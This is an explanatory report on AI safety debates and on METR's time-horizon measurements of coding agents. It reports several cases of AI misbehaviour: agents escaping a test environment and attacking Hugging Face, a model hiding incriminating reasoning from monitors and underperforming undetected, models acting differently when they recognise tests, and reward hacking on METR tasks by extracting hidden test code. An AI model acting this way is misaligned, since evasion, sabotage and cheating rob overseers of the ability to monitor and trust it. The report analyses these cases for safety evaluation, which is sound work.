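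This concession is important because slow adoption elsewhere would do little to hold back research inside AI companies. Narayanan still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

### Time to adapt, and resilience

If AI transforms the economy over decades, workers, firms and governments will have time to adjust. For dangers that arrive sooner, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time and would have to become increasingly intrusive. Kapoor and colleagues likewise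 criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI progress to keep society safe.

Phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords, is an example of where resilience matters. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the message. They also think some measures aimed at AI companies could help, such as testing models before release, which could give defenders more time to prepare if done well.

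Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption does not hold back attackers, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They think safety depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, so someone could accept their account of the economy but reject their account of the risks.

They are more relaxed about AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. They call a catastrophe caused by such AI speculative, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They also expect companies to test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. That safeguard is weaker if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues noted that some do. The AI Futures Project rejects setting speculative risks aside, and denies that people could control advanced AI without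 aligning it.

Naam cares most about transparency. He calls it irresponsible that Anthropic made METR withhold the most compelling evidence from its report on AI's role in Anthropic's progress, and he wants all AI companies to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Resilience also takes time to build, because a hospital has to adopt new defences through the same budgets, staff and procedures that slow its adoption of everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has an underwhelming record on resilience and is not known for the legislation, funding and coordination between agencies that their approach requires.

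## The view that preparation can advance alongside fast progress

Some people accept that AI is progressing fast but think developers can make it safe as they go. OpenAI has argued this for years, recently through its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest case for handing safety research to AI. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but stresses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, is a prominent opponent of slowing down.

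Pachocki hopes AI companies will slow down voluntarily, while Huang wants the US to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026) reports that Huang calls safety "an engineering problem" and the choice between speed and safety "a false choice", but also thinks a company should pause if it feels out of control. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relies more on markets. He argues in Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* that companies risk heavy liability if their models cause harm, and that trust will soon set the best agents apart. Liability is a weaker incentive against the worst outcomes, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

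### Finding problems by releasing models

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its model GPT-2. By early 2025 the company expected a series of gradually more useful systems instead. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that, with gradual progress, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, an approach the company calls iterative deployment.

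The argument rests on how hard it is to predict what a new technology will do. OpenAI observed in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan without real-world experience. A test team can try thousands of uses, but millions of customers will connect a model to tools and data the team never thought of.

Developers can also release a model in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model "critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, meaning that the model, GPT-6 Astra, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the release to add safety testing, then gave access to a limited set of organisations and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*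 (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the early access was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. But OpenAI promised paying customers the model within days, which is very little time to repair a large company's software, so restricting the strongest cyber capabilities probably protected more people than the early access did.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that the company's reasoning puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Learning from mistakes works well when the mistakes are small, but the first serious one may do too much harm. OpenAI answers that it can tighten the stages of release as the risks grow. It may restrict a model to trusted users, or keep the model private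 and release only tools that the model has built.

Tighter stages do not help if the harm happens before release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face weeks before Astra's launch. This weakens Huang's argument, reported in *黄仁勋发声* ("Jensen Huang speaks out") (Long Yue, 2026), that companies can safely use AI to improve AI internally because they test every product before they ship it. OpenAI has since extended the stages to its own staff. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra-class models must pass an alignment evaluation before anyone at the company uses them.

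Iterative deployment also assumes that the next model will resemble the current one. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects jumps in capability over the next few years to be at least as large as recent ones, and AI to increasingly drive its own development. If so, developers will learn less about the next model from each release, and will have less time to learn.

### Using agents for safety work

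An agent that can find a flaw in a program can often help repair it, and one that can run experiments can test other models. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help solve all remaining alignment problems. OpenAI later wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer.

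Pachocki gives two examples of safety methods that grew out of general progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, was also key to making early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, became possible only once models reasoned this way.

Carlsmith worries that a few slow human researchers can't keep up with automated capability research, so he proposes aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, because a safe superintelligence could do that research too, and it may well be much easier. Once such an AI exists, safety research can run faster and on a larger scale.

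The main difficulty is telling whether the AI's research is any good. Researchers can check some alignment research with experiments, as in other sciences. For more conceptual work, such as arguments about how a system far smarter than people would behave, reviewers often have little to rely on except their own reasoning. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

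An AI might also sabotage the research or hide how capable it is. Carlsmith would prefer to avoid using such an AI. If developers had to use one, he would restrict it to work they could check thoroughly, and only until they had learned how to rule out sabotage. He believes there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure is worryingly plausible.

Astra shows why checking may get harder. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected. The lower count is therefore weaker evidence of better alignment than it would be if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol. OpenAI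 asked for most of this evasion in tests, so it is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do.

### An illustration: AI speeds up both sides

Even excellent safety research by AI may come too late, because the same agents also speed up capability research. In an invented example, a dangerous capability is 12 months away and the safety work it requires will take 24 months. The table assumes that doubling the effort on safety work halves the time that work takes.

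| Situation | Capability arrives | Safety work finishes | Safety is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| AI doubles the speed of both | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| The same, with twice the effort on safety | Month 6 | Month 6 | 0 months |
| The same as the second row, but developers delay the capability by 6 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | 0 months |

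If capability research and safety preparation both move twice as fast, the delay shrinks from twelve months to six, but the models get as far beyond the danger point in those six months as they would have in twelve.

For safety work to finish on time without a change of plan, AI would have to speed it up at least twice as much as it speeds up capability work. Otherwise developers have to shift effort towards safety, slow their progress towards the capability, or both. With 50% more effort on safety, for example, the safety work would finish in month 8, and delaying the capability by two months would be enough. In practice, doubling the effort rarely halves the time, because some experiments have to wait for others and new researchers need training.

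AI may speed up some safety work more than capability research. Software repair is a good candidate, because tests can often check whether a patch works, and Carlsmith expects cybersecurity work to be easier to evaluate than conceptual alignment research. But AI may speed up alignment research less than capability research, since capability researchers have more scores they can train against. Carlsmith replies that work that is hard to check also slows the automation of capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem.

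Effort does not automatically shift towards safety. In August 2026 OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Some of that work may have been useful for safety, but restricting one model need not slow a company's overall research much.

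### Competition and who gets there first

Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. He thinks defenders have only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The reasoning isn't circular if other developers will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, so the argument depends on how much one company's restraint affects the others.

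The argument from competition is that if the more careful developers stop, less careful ones will take the lead and make the important decisions. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Pachocki also believes OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by working towards automated research.

American politicians make a similar argument about China. Senator Tim Scott said at a hearing on 3 December that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that two days earlier Huang had urged Congress not to "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Huang was objecting to limits on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales, and not to a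 slowdown. His wish to go fast "irrespective of anybody else" suggests he would want the same speed without a Chinese rival.

Every competitor can make the same argument, so each company may go faster than it thinks wise because it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Speed may not protect the lead either, since a follower that trains its model on the leader's outputs benefits when the leader moves faster. Axios (2026) reported that in July the White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using this technique, called distillation, on Anthropic's technology.

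Security might preserve a lead better than speed does, but it has gaps. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

People who accept the competition argument can still support a slowdown if others join it. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for slower progress. An agreement among American companies would not end the rivalry with China, but it need not give China the lead. A leader six months ahead could delay for almost that long and still be ahead, which would nearly close the gap in the illustration. But it would have to know how large its lead was and stop its rivals from stealing the results.

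### What waiting costs

If advanced AI could cure diseases or greatly extend life, some people who might have been saved would die during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count.

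Suppose a person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 400 with it, if it doesn't kill everyone at once. Launching it raises that person's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%, because a 10% chance of living 400 years gives an expected 40 years.

But this compares launching now with never launching. Whether to wait a year depends on how much safer waiting would make the launch. Roughly 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so on the same narrow measure a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 20% to 15%, waiting would clearly be better even for people alive today. In Bostrom's models, which also allow for safety progress, the best policy under many settings is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full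 deployment. Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2026) quotes his phrase for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Others object that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out most of what matters morally. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that it examines one moral perspective, which he would not necessarily endorse all things considered. Years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, he had argued that anyone who also counts the enormous number of possible future people should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace, because extinction would eliminate that entire future while a delay of a few years would lose very little of it.

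Huang told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI is a greater danger than the disasters people warn about. Long reports that Huang listed failed predictions at the September conference, including one that AI would replace radiologists within five years. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026), Dina reports that Huang puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. If the risk were zero, delaying AI to prevent such a disaster would be pointless. But past forecasts that were too early do not justify a figure of zero, and Cotra's forecast for 2026 failed because it was too cautious.

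People could also keep using existing models if work on new ones slowed. According to TechRadar, Amodei told the same audience as Huang that if development froze today, people would be getting perhaps 5% to 10% of AI's possible value. Altman and Pachocki, like Narayanan and Kapoor, compare AI to electricity. If AI's benefits spread as slowly as electricity's did, pausing new models for a few months would delay only a small part of them. The delay would matter more for cures that only a more capable model could find.

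### How OpenAI justifies continuing

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, and that it could not assume safety would keep pace with capability. Yet it says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI reconciles these positions by treating automated research as partly a way to find the missing answers. It aims for an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and says the benefits of such a system do not make rapid self-improvement a goal in itself. It also promises to slow or stop if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk.

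The company has acted on this promise. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and monitoring. The August restrictions on Astra followed only preliminary evidence of dangerous capabilities, rather than an incident. Both steps were much smaller than giving up the lead to a rival.

The plan is coherent if OpenAI can recognise an unacceptable risk in time and is willing to accept the consequences of stopping. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, doubts that companies should have to make this judgement alone. He wants mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Neither he nor the company's September account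 of its research gives a date or capability level at which OpenAI would stop if its competitors carried on.

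## How fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing

A developer that promises to stop before a risk becomes unacceptable needs to know how quickly its models are approaching that point. For coding agents, the most widely cited measure is how long the best models' time horizon, as measured by METR, takes to double. METR put this doubling time at about 7 months in March 2025, 131 days (about 4.3 months) in January 2026 and roughly 3.6 months in November 2026. These figures cover different periods and tasks, so they don't by themselves show that progress has sped up. But even at the slowest of these rates, the horizon more than triples every year.

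### From a set of tasks to a list of successes

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

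METR then times people on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. It leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow worker less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

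To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns their results. Staff use a small practice set of tasks to find and fix obvious problems, then run the agent (the model with its scaffold) six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The repeated runs show whether the agent succeeds at a task always, sometimes or never.

METR checks for reward hacking before accepting the scores. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models. In the summer of 2026 it still hadn't published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so its chart is an incomplete record of the best models.

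### How one curve gives two horizons

For each model METR fits a logistic curve, which here falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* · log₂(*h* / *t*)))

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. METR chooses the *h* and *b* that best match the model's successes and failures.

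The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = exp(*b* · log₂(*h* / *t*))

When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero, so the odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by exp(−*b*).

At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1. Setting the right-hand side equal to 4 and taking logarithms gives log₂(*h* / *t*₈₀) = ln 4 / *b*, or about 1.39 / *b*. This is how many times the 50% horizon must be halved to reach the 80% horizon. The shallower the curve, the further apart the two horizons are.

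Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. METR originally estimated that the model would succeed 50% of the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first length is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.4 doublings, so *b* is about 0.41 and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The predicted success rate is therefore 71% on a one-hour task and 40% on a task of 9 hours 38 minutes.

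### Is 50% success too low a bar?

Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success. His objection is strongest when a model's 50% and 80% time horizons are far apart. Opus 4.5's horizon is about five hours at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. Someone who wanted to leave it unsupervised would care much more about the 80% horizon, and even 80% success is too low for a lot of work.

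METR replies that it can't measure horizons well at much higher reliability levels. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. For example, extending the Opus 4.5 curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure depends more on the shape of the formula than on anything METR observed about rare failures.

METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. The two can diverge over short periods. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A few months later, Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% figure but added only two minutes to the 80% figure. Agents may have learned to do longer tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones.

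Part of the standstill may come from the method, though. METR (2026) explains that because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, better performance on hard tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on easier tasks. The standstill was also brief. Naam reads METR's 80% chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. Marcus is right that the 50% horizon greatly overstates what agents can do reliably, but the 80% horizon has grown rapidly too.

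### Three doubling times

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
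|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Leading models on a longer task set | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and is the source of the 7-month figure. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

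The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised trend measures something slightly different.

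Over the whole period since 2019, however, METR got the same doubling time of 196 days whether it used the old tasks throughout or the new ones for recent models. About half of the 65-day difference between 196 and 131 came from leaving out the models before 2023, and about half came from the change of tasks, along with small changes in which models METR included. The first half suggests that progress really did speed up after 2023, but the second may have nothing to do with the pace of AI.

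The November figure is weaker evidence of a further acceleration than it seems. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023, and longer than the 89 days it found for models since 2024. Press summaries by Newsroom America and Faisal both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That matches the January revision, but the chart METR published in March 2025 showed a doubling every seven months. Depending on which version the summaries meant, the doubling time has either changed slightly or nearly halved.

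A more basic objection is that METR's method would show steady exponential growth almost regardless of the facts. *How to game the METR plot* argues that because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. METR also mostly adds models it expects to set a record, and developers deliberately train on similar tasks. A reply in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* notes that many other curves fit the success rates and produce the same exponential trend.

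The reply is convincing on the main point. The choice of curve affects how much solving another task lengthens a model's horizon, but not how soon a company releases a model that solves it. If models had stopped improving in 2024, METR's line would have flattened. The remark about training is harder to answer, because a company that concentrates on tasks like METR's could lengthen its models' horizons faster than it improved their general abilities.

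### When the longest tasks are too short

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. They were long enough to measure the models of early 2025, but within a year they were too short, and METR's estimates became much less precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

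A calculation with invented numbers shows why the interval became so wide. Suppose a model's odds of success fall by a third with each doubling of task length, as they did for Opus 4.5, and METR gives it twenty tasks that take people 16 hours each. The model should solve about 7 of them if its horizon is 5 hours, about 9 if it is 12 hours, and about 14 if it is 66 hours. But the count can easily change by two or three depending on which tasks happen to be in the set, and running each task more times doesn't reduce that variation. METR needs more long tasks, including some that take people about 40 hours, because a model with a 12-hour horizon would fail most of those and one with a 66-hour horizon would solve most of them.

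The lack of failures also explains why the interval extends much further up than down. Failures on long tasks put an upper limit on a model's estimated horizon, and a model that solves almost every task has few failures. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had held the record for only two months. On the January trend, the best horizon should grow about 1.4-fold in two months, so the doubling was faster than expected. But the difference is small compared with an interval whose upper end is 13 times its lower end. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical artefact.

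The estimates also depend more on choices in the analysis when few tasks are still too hard for the models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that penalises extreme shapes in a fitted curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR considered its estimates unreliable above that level, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

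The longer tasks that METR added in November let it measure longer horizons. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is among the models that can finish tasks of about a working week. This fits the recent trend well. If the best horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 46 hours seven months later. With a 7-month doubling time, it would have been 24 hours. But the February and November figures come from different task sets, and if the February figure is off by a factor of two, the November result could fit either trend.

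A working week is also about twice the horizon that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied for the end of 2026, but less than half of the 100 hours Cotra guessed in March. That guess will turn out too high unless models released since Astra have much longer horizons.

### Three answers for one model

Cheating can distort a time horizon even more than a shortage of long tasks. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published three estimates of its 50% horizon, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In some runs the model had used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and it had also extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR did not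 consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure, since the model never did the task. Counting it as failure gives 11.3 hours, which is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those runs out gives 71 hours, which is too high if the model mostly cheated on tasks that were too hard for it, because this removes failures. Sol's real horizon probably lies between the two, but a sixfold range is too wide to show whether the model was ahead of or behind the trend.

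The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Notes from the Circus quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as reporting in July that every model it had tested for such behaviour tried to cheat. METR's reviewers can change a run's score when they spot cheating, but they can't observe how the model would have done without it. If newer models find more shortcuts, the choice of how to score those runs could change the measured growth rate even if the models' ability to complete tasks without cheating grows steadily.

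### Artificial tasks and uncertain human times

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the strongest published criticism of the whole method. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased group of people drawn from its own contacts.

METR has conceded much of the point about realism. Its original paper lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes four of them. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource well, and few penalize it severely for a mistake. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as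 a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

In METR's defence, it later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. Witkin replied in a comment on Transformer that this is not independent confirmation, because many of those horizons depend on guesses about how long the tasks would take people, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train their models intensively to do well on them.

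Witkin is right that similar tests with similar faults can't confirm one another, but the chart is still some evidence of progress. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 less than three years later, about a 180-fold increase. Even if the second figure should have been five hours, the models had improved greatly at a demanding kind of work. Companies' own records also show improvement on less tidy tasks. At OpenAI, for example, the estimated success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

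The objection about human testers raises a separate issue, because METR's measure depends on accurate human times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set, and the other times were estimates. The larger set narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, so the narrower interval leaves out one of the main sources of uncertainty.

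*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), added uncertainty about how long each task takes people, because METR's times rest on few human attempts or, where nobody succeeded, on estimates. This widened the uncertainty intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times suggest. If METR's times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

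The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. To see why, suppose every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded. Each model's horizon then doubles, and the whole line on the chart moves up without changing slope. Witkin's criticism of the sample therefore casts serious doubt on whether Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, but much less on how fast horizons are growing.

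Even the uncertainty about the level has a limited effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date on which models reach any given horizon by a little over four months.

An error in METR's human task times that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and has asked for the data needed to check. Suppose METR's time for a one-minute task is right, but its testers on 16-hour tasks were so good that a typical expert would need 32 hours. METR would then count 9.9 doublings between the two tasks when there were really 10.9. Horizons would be doubling about every 119 days instead of every 131, so a twofold error at one end of the range would change the doubling time by only about 9%.

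### Tasks that need judgement

In its November update, METR also tried to measure work that no program can score. It used open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI models and scoring philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

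Reports differ on the evaluation-design results. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

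The last two findings can both be true, because an evaluation could meet a minimum standard of quality and still be useless to researchers who already have better ones. But the rating for Opus 5.5 is hard to reconcile with the statement that no model cleared the bar. According to METR's quoted ratings, models improved noticeably at evaluation design within a year but had still not produced anything METR's researchers wanted to use.

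These ratings can't be turned into a doubling time. A time horizon combines around a thousand automatically scored runs, whereas an expert has to read and rate each proposed evaluation. A change in verbal grade also doesn't show how far a model still has to go. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

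The results support a limited version of the critics' case. Most of the tasks behind METR's chart are scored automatically, which also makes them the easiest kind to train on. A model could therefore double its time horizon several times without becoming much better at choosing what to test or recognising a good argument. It is still unclear whether this is happening, because METR hasn't measured judgement for long enough to compare how fast it is improving with how fast time horizons are growing.

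### Signs of a real acceleration or slowdown

The existing measurements are consistent with very different forecasts. In 2025 METR found that exponential growth fitted its data much better than either straight-line growth or hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, but the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* later fitted four growth curves to the January 2026 data. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

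New models could settle this, though not immediately. Suppose the doubling time is now 3.6 months and suddenly halves. About four months later, the best horizon would be 2.3 times as long as the old trend predicted. The upper end of the interval around METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 is also roughly 2.3 times the estimate, so one model that far above the trend would be suggestive and several would be good evidence. A slowdown would take about twice as long to notice. If the doubling time instead rose to 7.2 months, the best horizon would take nearly nine months to fall below the old trend by the same factor.

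*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a large share of companies' computing. A company can increase a small share many times over, but once the share is large, further growth depends mainly on buying more chips. The November figure shows no clear sign of this slowdown, but a trend fitted over several years changes little when growth slows only in the last few months. Listing the time between successive record horizons would reveal a slowdown sooner than an average doubling time would.

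The comparison also has to use the same tasks, the same start date and the same rule for cheating. In January METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its new tasks, partly because some older models were no longer available. If it changes the tasks again, it will need to run enough old and new models on both sets of tasks to separate improvements in the models from changes in the test.

Other measures can help where METR lacks suitable tasks. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam's rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon has doubled with each increase of about five points in the index, so a real acceleration should appear there too. If horizons grew much faster while the index kept its old pace, it would be more likely that developers had trained on tasks like METR's, or that METR had missed some cheating. Even if both accelerated, the evidence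 would not be conclusive, because companies also train for many of the benchmarks in the index.

As task horizons grow, it will become harder to measure how long the tasks take humans. Timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. METR will probably have to rely on estimated times for most of its longest tasks, as it did in January. If those estimates gradually became too long, the chart would show an acceleration even if the models weren't improving any faster.

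## Whether test scores carry over to real software work

Even a perfect time horizon measurement would mostly show how well agents do on tasks that a program can score. Employers care more about whether experienced developers accept the agents' code, how often agents finish the jobs staff give them, and whether customers get more software. By these standards, agents have done much worse than their test scores suggest. But several of the studies cover models from 2025, and the latest company data show rapid improvement.

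### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a shared software project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (10 March 2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the changes addressed 95 of its 500 problems. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

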